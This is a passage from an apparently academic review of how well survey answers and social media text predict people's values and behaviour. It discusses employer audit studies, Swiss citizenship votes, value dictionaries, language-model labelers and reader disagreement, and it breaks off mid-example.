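In *Walking the Talk?*, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) compared what Milwaukee employers said with what they had done. Pager had sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs at 350 businesses. The men in each pair were either both white or both Black, and they took turns claiming a drug conviction and time in prison. Some months later, interviewers phoned the employers, described an applicant much like the one with the conviction, and asked how likely they would be to hire him. Just under 200 employers answered.

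| Applicant | Employers who said they were likely to hire him | Employers who called him back |
|---|---|---|
| White, with a conviction | 62% | 17% |
| Black, with a conviction | 62% | 5% |
| White, no conviction | Not asked | 34% |
| Black, no conviction | Not asked | 14% |

These employers said on the telephone that they would accept former prisoners but mostly ignored them when they applied. LaPiere's hotelkeepers did the reverse, refusing guests in writing but accepting them in person.

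Part of the gap between 62% and 17% arises because a willing employer may still prefer another applicant. Even white men without a conviction heard back from only a third of employers. But competition for jobs can't easily explain why employers showed no racial preference on the telephone, yet called back white men with a conviction more than three times as often as Black men with one.

Employers who said they were likely to hire a former prisoner were also no more likely than the others to have called one back. So the survey was wrong about how willing employers were overall, and it didn't identify the more willing ones. With so few callbacks, Pager and Quillian could have missed a weak correlation, but they would probably have found a strong one.

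### Swiss votes on citizenship

The best evidence that survey choices can match real ones comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities there voted by secret ballot on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet listing each applicant's country of origin, age, education, language skills and other characteristics. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared the voting results with the answers of a representative sample from the same population, who judged invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics.

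The researchers tested several survey designs. In the vignettes, respondents read a short paragraph about an applicant. In the conjoint designs, they saw a table of randomly varied characteristics. Some respondents saw one applicant at a time, and others saw two. The paired conjoint, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, came closest to the real votes. On average, its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were within two percentage points of those from the votes.

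This is far better than the other results would suggest, partly because the survey closely reproduced what voters had in front of them, as the most detailed version of the Cambridge experiment did. Voting is also unusually similar to answering a survey. Voters could reject applicants in private, without giving anything up or having to face them. By contrast, Pager's employers had a business to run, and FeldmanHall's participants could lose up to £200.

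The match concerns the effects of applicants' characteristics, which a survey can get right even when it gets the overall rejection rate wrong. Suppose 30% of respondents reject Dutch applicants and 50% reject Turkish ones, while the real figures are 40% and 60%. The survey would correctly measure the effect of origin as 20 percentage points but understate how often voters reject applicants. Because the ballots were secret, nobody could check whether individual respondents voted the way they answered. The Swiss study therefore supports using careful surveys to learn what sways a population, but it cannot show how well they predict an individual's choices.

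### Answers that make a good impression

Social desirability is people's tendency to give answers they think others will approve of. A Milwaukee employer who cares little about fairness may still want to sound fair to a caller from a university. Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) quotes Bostyn as suggesting that people deciding about hypothetical mice can likewise pick the most socially acceptable option, since they will not have to live with the result. He noticed that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic about it.

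A list experiment can reduce this pressure by letting people hide their answer. Suppose researchers give half of a group of employers four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, and the average is 2.1. The other half get the same four statements plus "I would not hire a former prisoner", and their average is 2.5. The difference of 0.4 means about 40% agree with the added statement, although no employer has admitted to it. The method estimates a share of the group, so it can't help predict what a particular employer will do.

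A conjoint table also partly hides people's reasons. A respondent who rejects a Turkish applicant with weak German and little schooling does not reveal which of the three was decisive. But hiding reasons this way does not always make people's answers match their behavior. Each employer in Milwaukee heard about only one applicant, so none had to rank a Black man below a white man, yet their answers showed no trace of the discrimination in their callbacks.

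Social desirability is also a poor explanation for much of the Cambridge result. It seems more likely that people who read the short scenario sincerely misjudged what they would do. If they had mainly wanted to look kind, people given the most detailed hypothetical version should have wanted that just as much. But that group said they would keep most of the money, even though they had met the person who would supposedly suffer and generosity would have cost them nothing.

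### When the laboratory task is the worse measure

A mismatch between what people say and what they do doesn't always mean the statement was wrong. For traits such as self-control, questionnaires and laboratory tasks that supposedly measure the same thing correlate weakly. Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht (2020) argue in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* that the fault often lies with the behavioral task.

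Their first reason is that many tasks measure differences between people unreliably. In the Stroop task, people name the color of printed words and take longer when the word "red" appears in blue. Psychologists like the task because nearly everyone slows down, but if they all slow down by a similar amount, it is hard to distinguish one person from another by their scores.

The usual way of scoring makes this worse. A person's score is the difference between their times on mismatched and matched words. If the two times are equally reliable and vary equally between people, then

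reliability of the difference = (reliability of each time − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose each response time has an excellent reliability of .90 and the two correlate .80, because people who are fast on one kind of word are fast on the other. The reliability of the difference is (.90 − .80) / (1 − .80), or only .50. Subtracting removes the general speed that both times measure well and keeps the random error of both. A score this noisy will correlate weakly with even a very accurate questionnaire.

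Their second reason is that the two methods measure different things. On a self-control questionnaire, people report how they usually behave across months of ordinary situations in which they set their own goals. A task measures how well they perform for a few minutes when an experimenter has told them what to do. Someone can do very well at naming colors and still never get up when the alarm rings. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose, which will often mean using a questionnaire to study lasting differences between people.

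This is a good reason not to expect too much from one dramatic choice in a laboratory, but it does not show that the questionnaire is right. A questionnaire can be reliable because people hold a steady but mistaken picture of themselves. An employer who always says he would hire former prisoners is giving a reliable answer, even if he would not hire them. The argument about difference scores also does not apply to callbacks or votes.

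In the study with human volunteers, each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict their second. The second choice was not an exact repeat, since someone had already received a shock. But if people's own choices don't predict what they will choose a few minutes later, a questionnaire from two weeks before is unlikely to do much better.

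## How are values inferred from social media text, and how accurately?

Questionnaires cover only people who agree to answer them, but many others have left years of posts online. Software can analyze posts from millions of people at little cost, and computer scientists and psychologists have tried several ways of inferring values from them. To judge how accurate these methods are, we first need to know what they are meant to measure.

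### The writer's values and the post's values

Suppose Anna shares a photo of a rescued hen with the words "Everyone deserves a second chance." To check a guess about whether Anna cares about nature and other living things, a researcher needs her answers to a questionnaire. A researcher studying what the post expresses to the people who see it needs their ratings of the post instead. Readers will see universalism in it even if Anna posted the photo only because a friend runs the shelter.

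Studies that count words to infer values have mostly checked their results against writers' questionnaires, while studies of language models have mostly checked theirs against readers' labels. Both might be said to measure values in text, but doing well on one test is little evidence of doing well on the other. A program could agree perfectly with readers and still be wrong about the writer because the readers are wrong too.

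### Counting ordinary words

For *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (2014), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues asked Reddit users to answer the 21 portraits and collected up to 1,000 of each person's latest posts and comments. They kept 799 people, who had written about 20,000 words each on average. LIWC, a widely used program, then scored each person on more than 60 word categories, such as family, anxiety and swearing, by the share of their words that belonged to each. Because two or three portraits measure a single value poorly, the researchers merged the ten values into five groups, with hedonism as a group of its own.

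Some of the links between words and values make sense. People high in self-transcendence used more words like "we" and "worry", people high in conservation swore less, and people high in hedonism wrote less about work. No single word category correlated much above .18 with any group of values. When the researchers combined the categories into one formula for each group, the scores correlated .35 to .41 with the questionnaire, which is 14% to 18% of the variance.

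These figures are probably too high, because a formula fits the people it was built on better than it fits anyone else, and the researchers don't mention testing theirs on a separate group. With 799 people and about 50 categories, even categories unrelated to values would seem to explain about 6% of the variance.

A second test was stricter. The researchers trained programs on nine-tenths of the users and had them guess which of the remaining tenth were above the median on a group of values. Given one person from the upper half and one from the lower, the best programs ranked the right person higher 56% to 61% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to correlations of only about .13 to .24. (Part of the drop arises because sorting people into halves throws information away.)

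Chen and colleagues accept that this is too weak to classify individuals, but suggest it could still help a charity look for volunteers. Most people at the top of a list ranked by predicted self-transcendence would be above average in actual self-transcendence.

### A dictionary of value words

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) presents a word list designed to measure values, which LIWC's categories were not. The researchers gathered candidate words from Schwartz's questionnaires, a thesaurus of value terms and the 20,000 most common words online. At least two experts assigned each word to one of the ten values or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then kept words that tended to appear with others for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text, such as blogs and novels. The final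 list has 1,068 words.

A program scores a text by calculating the share of its words that belong to each value, then adjusting for how many value words the text contains overall, much as Schwartz adjusts for people who rate everything highly. Words in the dictionary count toward a value whether they are positive or negative. For example, "safe" and "danger" both count toward security, because the researchers expect people who care about security to write about both.

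They tested the dictionary on people who had also filled out the Schwartz Value Survey. One group had written essays about their values and their past week for a study by Ryan Boyd and colleagues. Dictionary scores from these essays correlated with questionnaire scores at .12 to .31 for seven of the ten values. Scores from another group's Facebook updates correlated at .10 to .16 for six values. The other correlations were too small to distinguish from chance.

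Ponizovskiy and colleagues also checked how well the dictionary recovers each person's ranking of the ten values. The table compares their results with those of an earlier study in which someone close to the person guessed the person's values.

| Source of the guess | Match with the person's own ranking | Match after removing what most people share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook updates | .33 | .10 |
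| Essays on values and the past week | .41 | .20 |
| Someone who knows the person well | .80 | .66 |

The middle column makes every method look more accurate than it is. Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so a program that gave everyone the same average ranking would do quite well without using their text at all. The last column measures how well a method detects the ways a person's values differ from the average. By that measure, Facebook updates reveal very little, at least when the program works by counting words.

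More text would help only up to a point. Among 1,235 bloggers who wrote in both 2003 and 2004, the two years' adjusted scores correlated .32 on average. A person's values are unlikely to change that much in a few months, so most of the difference probably comes from what the bloggers happened to write about.

Inferring power, security and conformity from text failed in both groups, and more text would not necessarily help. On Facebook, people who used many words about power and security tended to value self-direction, and people who used many words about benevolence tended to value tradition and conformity. The researchers propose that talking about power makes a bad impression, so independent people are the ones who risk it, while people who value tradition and conformity talk about kindness because others expect it. If so, people's words do carry information about their values, but sometimes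 about a different value from the one the words name.

### Using the links between values

Word-count methods treat each value separately, although Schwartz's circle implies that someone high in conservation is probably low in openness to change. In *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users*, Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) built a model that accounts for this relationship. They recruited 125 students in Singapore, who completed the Schwartz Value Survey and shared their Facebook archives. They also added local words to LIWC, such as "chim" (difficult), and used the interests and groups listed in students' profiles.

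The model first predicts each of the same five groups of values separately, then adjusts each prediction using the other four. For openness to change, the learned weights are 4.28 for the first openness prediction and −1.42 for the conservation prediction. A rise of .3 in predicted conservation therefore lowers the final openness score about as much as a fall of .1 in predicted openness.

Given one student from the upper half and one from the lower, the full model ranked the upper-half student higher 72% to 87% of the time. On the same students, a version of Chen's method did so 44% to 62% of the time, and a commercial IBM product 47% to 59%.

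That is a big improvement, but 125 students is a very small sample. The researchers tried different numbers of word categories and kept the number that worked best on these same students, which makes the result look better than it would on new people. They had no second group with questionnaires to test it on.

They nevertheless applied the model to 85,308 Twitter users in Singapore whose values nobody had measured. Their only check was whether the predicted values formed Schwartz's circle, and the values did. Predicted self-enhancement, for instance, correlated −.71 with predicted self-transcendence. But a model that lowers one score when the opposite one rises will produce this pattern even if it is wrong about most people. The Twitter users had also written only about 111 posts each in the period studied, compared with an average of 3,067 per student on Facebook.

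### Language models as labelers

Counting words cannot distinguish a warning from a joke about warnings. Suppose Anna's brother posts: "Everyone keeps warning me about the danger. Stay safe at home, then. I'm swimming across the whole lake at midnight." Three of the post's 20 words ("warning", "danger" and "safe") are security words, and we assume the dictionary contains none of the others. The last column shows invented ratings that a language model might give if asked to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly the post expresses each value.

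| Value | Dictionary (share of words) | Labeler (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 15% | 0 |
| Stimulation | 0% | 5 |
| Self-direction | 0% | 4 |
| Tradition | 0% | 0 |

The labeler describes this post better. The dictionary's makers could reply that they never meant to score a single post, and that over thousands of words people write most about what matters to them. But if the brother makes fun of caution every week, he writes about it often without valuing it. Still, interpreting each sentence better doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of a person's values. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues tried a program that took account of words like "not", "very" and "but", the average correlation with the essay writers' questionnaires fell slightly, from .16 to .14.

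The labeler also gave both security and tradition a zero, although the brother rejects security and says nothing about tradition. In *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a labeler rated values from 1 (the writer shows the opposite of the value) to 5, or answered "no data". In pilot tests without the "no data" option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up.

Labelers' accuracy depends on the texts and on who decides which labels are correct. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested labelers on short written arguments. People had already marked which of 20 values each argument appeals to. The main measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the values that people marked and adds few others. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored .52 when it received all the definitions and gave all its answers at once. Older language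 models that the researchers had trained for the task scored about .42, though the best entry in an earlier competition had reached .56.

The researchers got to .69 by dividing the work between two models. A smaller model, trained on labeled arguments and on explanations of the labels, judged each argument five times. The researchers accepted the values it chose in almost all five runs and sent only the doubtful ones, on average about three of the 20, to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then had far fewer definitions to read, which made it cheaper and more accurate. However, values are easier to infer from arguments than from most posts, because people who argue usually give reasons.

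Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had 20 language models name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best one was right 86% of the time. The right value was among a model's top three choices 89% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general labeling habits would produce.

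Some labeling errors went mostly in one direction. Models labeled 30% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 3% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In the researchers' example, a model treats a demand for equal access as a story of charitable care. If Anna wrote often about the rights of strangers, such a model might label her as devoted to her friends. Analyzing more of her posts would not correct this, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

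The 86% measures agreement with answers chosen by two other language models. The researchers used only the texts on which those two models agreed, about a third of the texts both had labeled. Twelve people then checked the answers, two for each text. A single person matched the official answer 78% of the time, less often than the best model did, but the two people checking a text matched each other only 62% of the time. Language models may have had an advantage on this test because its answers came from language models.

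*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a language model could infer writers' own values from their messages. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for a month, sending about 160 messages each on average, and a language model then predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched their actual answers moderately well overall, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since almost anybody would be pleased to read that they like to think for themselves.

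### Readers disagree about what a post expresses

The most thorough study of readers is *Whose Values?* by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026). They collected 265,442 posts from the feeds of 281 X users in the United States and selected 5,211, making sure to include values that are rare online. Then 1,079 people completed training and passed a short test on what the values mean. Each person rated 30 posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's newer theory.

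The researchers measured how closely two raters agreed on a post by calculating the rank correlation between their orderings of the 19 values. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how well various ratings agreed with those of a single reader.

| Compared with one reader | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | .17 |
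| Another reader | .20 |
| The average of the post's other readers | .26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | .29 |
| A model adjusted to that reader | .33 |

Two people who have learned the same definitions still see quite different values in the same post. One post in the study was about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher when he turned professional. One reader saw gratitude toward people who help us and rated the post as caring and dependability. Another wrote that it "is about his success" and saw achievement, and it is hard to say that either reader was wrong.

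Readers also seem to find their own values in other people's posts. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it. If Anna's mother values tradition and Anna doesn't, they may disagree about whether a cousin's wedding post expresses tradition because of their own values, not the cousin's.

The correlations make readers seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose one reader sees only caring in a post and rates every other value zero, while a second sees only humility. They agree on 17 of 19 values, yet their rank correlation is about −.06. If both see no values in the post, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the analysis. On the 0-to-6 scale, a reader's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.1 points. The difference was 1.6 points for caring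 and humility and 0.4 for personal security, probably because hardly anyone saw personal security in any post.

Epstein and colleagues improved on plain GPT-4o in two steps. They first trained it on posts from a set of 1,000 that many people had rated, using the average ratings of the 600 posts with the most agreement. After this step alone, the model agreed with a typical reader about as well as the average of eight or more other people would. Its ratings differed from the crowd's average by 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for a single reader.

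The second step was to model each reader. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers chose the 25 post-value pairs that best captured how people differ. Everyone in the main study also rated these 25 pairs. A statistical model then learned to predict a person's rating of a new post from the trained GPT-4o's rating and the person's 25 answers. If somebody saw humility in posts where most people saw none, the model would predict that they would see it in other posts too.

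The researchers describe the rise from .20 to .33 as a 66% improvement. More than two-thirds of that rise came from training on the crowd, and modeling the individual raised the figure only from .29 to .33. The test used new posts but not new people, so the gain could be smaller for readers whose ratings were not available to the model. Still, the labeler predicts a reader's ratings better when it has a little information about that reader, so the disagreement between readers can't be only carelessness.

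Newer, stronger models than GPT-4o may well do better without extra training. But a single label can't match every reader when readers disagree. This problem also affects systems that already use such labels, such as the one in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which lets people re-rank their feeds by value. None of these ratings shows what the writers of the posts valued, because no one asked the writers about their values.

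### A few people write most of the posts

Even a perfect labeler would give a misleading picture of a population if some people post far more than others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people write 80% of all posts. A certain value is important to 60% of these frequent posters and 20% of everyone else. Within each group, everybody posts equally often.

| | People | People who hold the value | Posts | Posts by people who hold the value |
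|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent posters | 100 | 60 | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 180 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 10,000 | 5,200 (52%) |

Fewer than a quarter of the people hold the value, but they write more than half of the posts. Someone who reads posts at random would think the value is about twice as common as it is, even though every writer is sincere and the reader judges each of them correctly.

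The split between the two groups is realistic. In 2019 the Pew Research Center reported that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter had written 80% of all tweets by American adults. The 125 students in Singapore had each written between 12 and 20,971 Facebook posts. These figures don't measure how much the values of frequent posters differ from everyone else's, and the 60% and 20% are invented. Unequal posting would not matter here if the two groups had the same values.

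Counting each writer once removes most of the error if the researcher knows who wrote what, but it still misses people who write nothing. If 400 of the other 900 people never post, and they hold the value as often as the remaining 500, a count of writers gives 160 out of 600, or 27%.

Studies also tend to exclude people who post little. Of 1,305 Reddit users who gave valid answers, Chen and colleagues kept the 799 for whom they could collect at least 100 posts or comments. The cutoff is reasonable, because nobody can infer much from a dozen posts, but it means the published accuracy applies to people who write a lot.

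### Subjects and audiences

People also choose what to write about. If Anna uses her account only to trade hiking tips, her posts will say a lot about nature and nothing about her mother, even if she cares about her mother very much. Ponizovskiy and colleagues warn that a diary will reveal more values than a warehouse logbook. Context can even reverse the value a word expresses. US Republican Party texts contain many words about freedom, which the dictionary counts toward openness to change, but the researchers point out that the party often uses such words to defend existing arrangements, for example on guns.

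An audience can also reward some values and punish others. In a 2021 paper, William Brady and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their posts. When users received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage, they were more likely to express outrage later. Approval had the same effect in two experiments with a total of 240 people. Someone's posts may become angrier about injustice over the years because anger gets attention. A labeler would then report a growing concern for justice, even if the person's questionnaire answers had not changed.

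Public posts are also hard to interpret because friends, colleagues and relatives may all read them. People can adapt private messages to one reader at a time, so Koo and colleagues used private chats to study whether the same person shows different values to different people. Eighteen participants, most of them students, uploaded 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model rated the participant's values in each conversation, and a program averaged the ratings into one profile per relationship.

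The profiles differed enough that a program could identify which relationship a conversation came from 37% of the time using only its value ratings, compared with 23% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement toward one person than another. When they had an opinion, it matched the direction of the system's finding 71% of the time. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so agreement on smaller ones is probably lower.

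One participant led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led. He thought this reflected what each role required, which seems more likely than his having two sets of values. A second participant scored high on achievement in a chat group about finishing video games as fast as possible, where it would have been difficult to avoid talking about achievement. These differences come from roles and subjects as much as from any wish to make an impression, and the study cannot separate these influences.

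Participants also pointed out the labeler's mistakes. It labeled one man's joke to his mother as a sign that he cared little about universalism. Another participant's chat seemed to contain threats and religious language, but these were part of a running joke about *The Exorcist*. The chats also left out some information. One man said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested, and another texted his friends but called his father whenever something was important.

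## Do values inferred from text predict what the writers do?

A values score inferred from someone's posts can predict their behavior well even if it matches their questionnaire answers poorly. Questionnaires about broad values predict single acts only weakly, so a text-based score that differs from them may capture something they don't measure. The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of essays.

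### Two essays and a questionnaire

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them three tasks in random order. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, wrote for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past seven days, and completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The researchers objected to questionnaires because people can only answer what somebody thought to ask. Someone who describes her values freely might write "be a good mother", which is not on Schwartz's list.

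The researchers used software that removes rare words and grammatical words such as "the", and reduces the rest to a base form, so that "worked" and "working" both count as "work". It then groups words that tend to occur in the same essays into themes. One theme in the values essays contained "work", "job", "hard", "best" and "goal", and the researchers named it Work. They found 16 themes in the values essays, including Empathy and Honesty, and 27 in the essays about the past week, including Chores, Gaming and Petcare. A person's score for a theme is essentially the share of their words in it.

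Boyd and colleagues print one participant's values essay in full. Its Work score is 4.76%, more than four times the average, and they argue that scores like this reveal guiding principles that the person's survey answers did not. But the essay has only 84 words, so the score comes from just four words. Judging by the theme's word list, two of these are "work" and "hard", and the other two are uses of "best" that have nothing to do with work ("I try my best to maintain a positive attitude" and "hoping for the best").

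### Does language have an edge?

The researchers counted a link whenever an essay theme or a Schwartz value explained at least 1% of the variance in a behavior theme (a correlation of at least .10 in either direction). Themes from the values essay were linked to 14 of the 27 behavior themes, and Schwartz values from the survey were linked to 6. Boyd and colleagues concluded that language has a "predictive edge" over questionnaires.

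With so many comparisons, some links will appear by chance. Among 767 people, two unrelated scores correlate this strongly about 0.56% of the time. The table shows how many links to expect by chance, which is that rate multiplied by the number of comparisons, and a rough count of the links the researchers found.

| | Schwartz survey | Values essay |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 10 | 16 |
| Comparisons with 27 behavior themes | 270 | 432 |
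| Links expected by chance | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Links found | About 15 | About 25 |
| Links as a share of comparisons | About 6% | About 6% |
| Behavior themes with at least one link | 6 | 14 |

Both methods produced about ten times as many links as chance would, so luck doesn't explain the difference between 14 and 6. But a given essay theme was no more likely than a given Schwartz value to be linked to a given behavior. The essays covered more behaviors partly because they supplied more predictors. The survey's links were also concentrated on fewer behaviors, probably because Schwartz's values are related to each other, so a single behavior can be linked to several of them.

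Most of the links were also small, with correlations between .10 and .20. If half the people score high on a theme and half of all the people do a certain thing, a correlation of .10 means 55 of 100 high scorers do it, compared with 45 of 100 low scorers.

The "behavior" was measured from another essay by the same person, often containing the same words. "Child" belongs to a family theme in both sets of essays, and "friend", "money" and "spend" also appear in both. A mother who mentions her child in each essay therefore contributes to a link between valuing family and caring for it. That link may be real, or it may reflect only that she has a child. Boyd and colleagues also asked closed questions about recent behavior and report that the answers corresponded very strongly to the essays. This makes it less likely that the essays distorted what people did during their weeks, but the answers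 were still self-reports.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of format from that of specificity, because the essays were both free text and more specific than the survey questionnaire. Being a good mother is much more closely related to last week's activities than benevolence is, so it should predict them better in any format under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of correspondence. A survey question about being a good parent might have predicted them just as well as the essays did.

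Ponizovskiy and colleagues, who included Boyd himself, later also argued that it is unsurprising that themes drawn from a set of texts explain more of the variation in those texts than Schwartz's theory does. They warned that such themes hardly generalize to other texts.

### The same posts on both sides

Boyd and colleagues' second study partly addresses this problem because it applied the 16 essay themes to new people. They scored the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. To represent behavior, they extracted 30 new themes from the same updates. Of these users, 1,260 had also completed the Schwartz survey. The essay themes were again linked to many more behavior themes than the survey was.

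This time, the researchers removed from the behavior themes any word that also appeared in a value theme. The two scores still aren't independent, because different words can belong to the same phrase. "God" counted toward the value theme about faith, and "bless" toward a behavior theme about religion, so someone who ends every update with "God bless" will score on both, whether or not they go to church.

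Even a small overlap of this kind is enough to produce a correlation. If what a person likes to write about accounts for a tenth of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, they will correlate at .10, the researchers' threshold. The survey scores did not have this overlap, because people answered the survey separately from their posts.

In addition, some of the themes did not describe behavior. One consisted of words such as "tornado" and "thunderstorm", and severe weather happens to people regardless of their values. The researchers acknowledge that the themes cover what people think about as well as what they do.

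Later work has only partly solved this problem. *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities* (Wilson, 2019), by a co-author of the essay study, presents models that predict people's activities from their language and inferred values. Wilson looked for tweets in which people clearly stated that they had done something. "I went to the gym" is better evidence than the word "gym", but it still depends on what people choose to report. Silva and colleagues related the inferred values of Twitter users in Singapore to their online behavior, but they had inferred those values from activity on the same platform.

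### Professors who tweet about racial justice

Much stronger evidence comes from *Virtue Signals* (Angeli and Lowe, 2025), which compared what American academics tweeted with how they treated students. Angeli and Lowe searched tweets from January 2020 to March 2022 for phrases such as "racial justice" and "black lives". They classified academics who had used at least one such phrase as vocal (62%) and the rest as silent. In a random sample of 450 that they read by hand, nobody had tweeted against racial justice.

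Angeli and Lowe then emailed 11,450 of these academics, none of whom were Black. Each received one message from an invented student asking for an online meeting about graduate study. The researchers randomly gave half of the students distinctively Black names and half distinctively white ones. The table shows roughly how many academics agreed to meet, calculated from the differences Angeli and Lowe report.

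| | Student with a Black name | Student with a white name |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal academics | 33% | 31% |
| Silent academics | 24% | 29% |

Silent academics favored white students by 5.3 percentage points, and vocal academics favored Black students by 1.9 points, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was far too large to be due to chance, and it was still about 5 points after the researchers accounted for gender, department, political views, how much the academics tweeted and several other characteristics.

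Vocal academics may have expected to gain publicly from recruiting a Black student. This was tested by mentioning in some emails that the student was the first in their family to attend college, which outsiders are less likely to notice than race. Vocal academics were more favorable than silent academics to these students too, and had 41% more Black co-authors.

The difference between 24% and 33% is useful to a Black student deciding whom to write to, but it amounts to a correlation of only about .10 between tweeting and agreeing to meet a Black student. That is about as small as the weakest links that Boyd and colleagues counted, though here the researchers recorded the behavior themselves. Because each academic received only one email, the study could compare how vocal and silent academics behaved on average, but it could not show whether any particular professor discriminates.

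Tweets about racial justice also express an attitude toward one issue, and the behavior concerned the same issue. A broad value inferred from everything a person posts would probably predict the replies less well.

### When more people are watching

Angeli and Lowe found that tweets predicted behavior less well when posting brought more attention. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, many academics felt pressure to speak out. Tweets from a quieter period several months later predicted which academics treated Black and white students differently, and tweets from the immediate aftermath added no further information. Retweets also predicted how academics treated students, while original tweets, which bring the writer more credit, added nothing to the prediction.

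One would expect this if some people post mainly to be seen. When a post gets little attention, mostly people who care about the issue write one. When it gets a lot, people who care less join in, and it becomes harder to tell the two groups apart.

A second study compared a public post with a private answer. Angeli and Lowe gave 1,704 Twitter users, none of them Black, $5 and asked how much they wanted to donate to the NAACP, an American civil rights organization. Participants could then retweet one of its messages, and they privately rated their support for it from 0 to 100. The 13% who retweeted had donated 53% more than the others (about $2.23 compared with $1.46).

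Because the donation came first, some people may have retweeted to be consistent with it. But tweets that participants wrote in 2020 predicted their donations more than three years later just as well.

To compare the retweet fairly with the private rating, the researchers counted a rating as support only if it was at least 79, which made the number of "supporters" of the NAACP almost equal to the number of people who retweeted it. The public retweet was 23% less informative about donations than private support, although a difference this size could be chance (p = .19). The full rating would probably have predicted donations better than the cutoff did, because the cutoff treats answers of 70 and 5 the same.

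Pager and Quillian found no such link between what employers in Milwaukee said and what they did, but Angeli and Lowe studied more than 70 times as many people and so could detect much weaker links.

### Whole cities and a whole century

Other studies compare words with recorded behavior without knowing whether the same people wrote the words and acted. Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, did this for the 20th century. They chose three words for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "luxury", "pleasure" and "delight" for hedonism. For each year, they calculated the share of American newspaper pages that contained all three. They compared each value's share with a national statistic, such as alcohol consumption for hedonism and the number of films released for stimulation.

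Values correlated .56 on average with the statistics meant to match them, and .07 with the others. Two things that change steadily over a century often correlate for that reason alone, so the researchers also accounted for the year. The averages then fell to .33 for matching pairs and .02 for the rest, which still supports the words they chose to measure the values.

Individual results are harder to explain. Power words correlated .33 with military service, their intended match, but .79 with donations to the charity United Way and .85 with a low rate of births outside marriage. It is also unclear whether the words or the behavior came first. The strongest match was between stimulation words and films released per person, at .89. But newspapers carried film advertisements, so more films may have led to more words about thrills and excitement in their pages.

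Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) collected 18 million tweets, sent over a period of weeks, from cities where people protested after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody in 2015. A program trained on 4,800 hand-labeled tweets identified those that expressed moral concerns. On days with violent protests, there were 1.88 times as many moral tweets as on days without protests, while peaceful protests made no clear difference.

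People may tweet about violence after it happens, so Mooijman and colleagues used moral tweets from the previous four hours to predict the number of arrests in Baltimore each hour. An increase of one standard deviation in moral tweets, on a logarithmic scale, predicted 1.27 times as many arrests, after accounting for earlier arrests. But arrests also predicted later moral tweets. Arrests are an imperfect sign of violence, and only four days in the data had violent protests. The researchers call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

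A police department might still use such a forecast to decide when to send more officers, but it would not help them decide whom to watch, because the study did not link any arrest to a person's tweets. Many of the tweets came from people in other cities, who could not have been arrested in Baltimore that hour.

Moral language can also be associated with support for a cause without making people act on it. *Moral framing and charitable donation* (Hoover, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) found that tweets about Hurricane Sandy that expressed care and loyalty tended to support donating. People in the paper's experiments thought that appeals using such language would motivate donors, but the appeals had no reliable effect on what people said they would give or on what they gave.

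PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign them* similarly reports that petitions did not gather more signatures when people posted them with moral outrage. Both findings concern how words affect readers, and the writers may well have donated or signed.

### Why a prediction can work for groups and fail for individuals

Suppose 100 people live in each of three towns, and a researcher counts who posts about helping others and who donates to a food bank.

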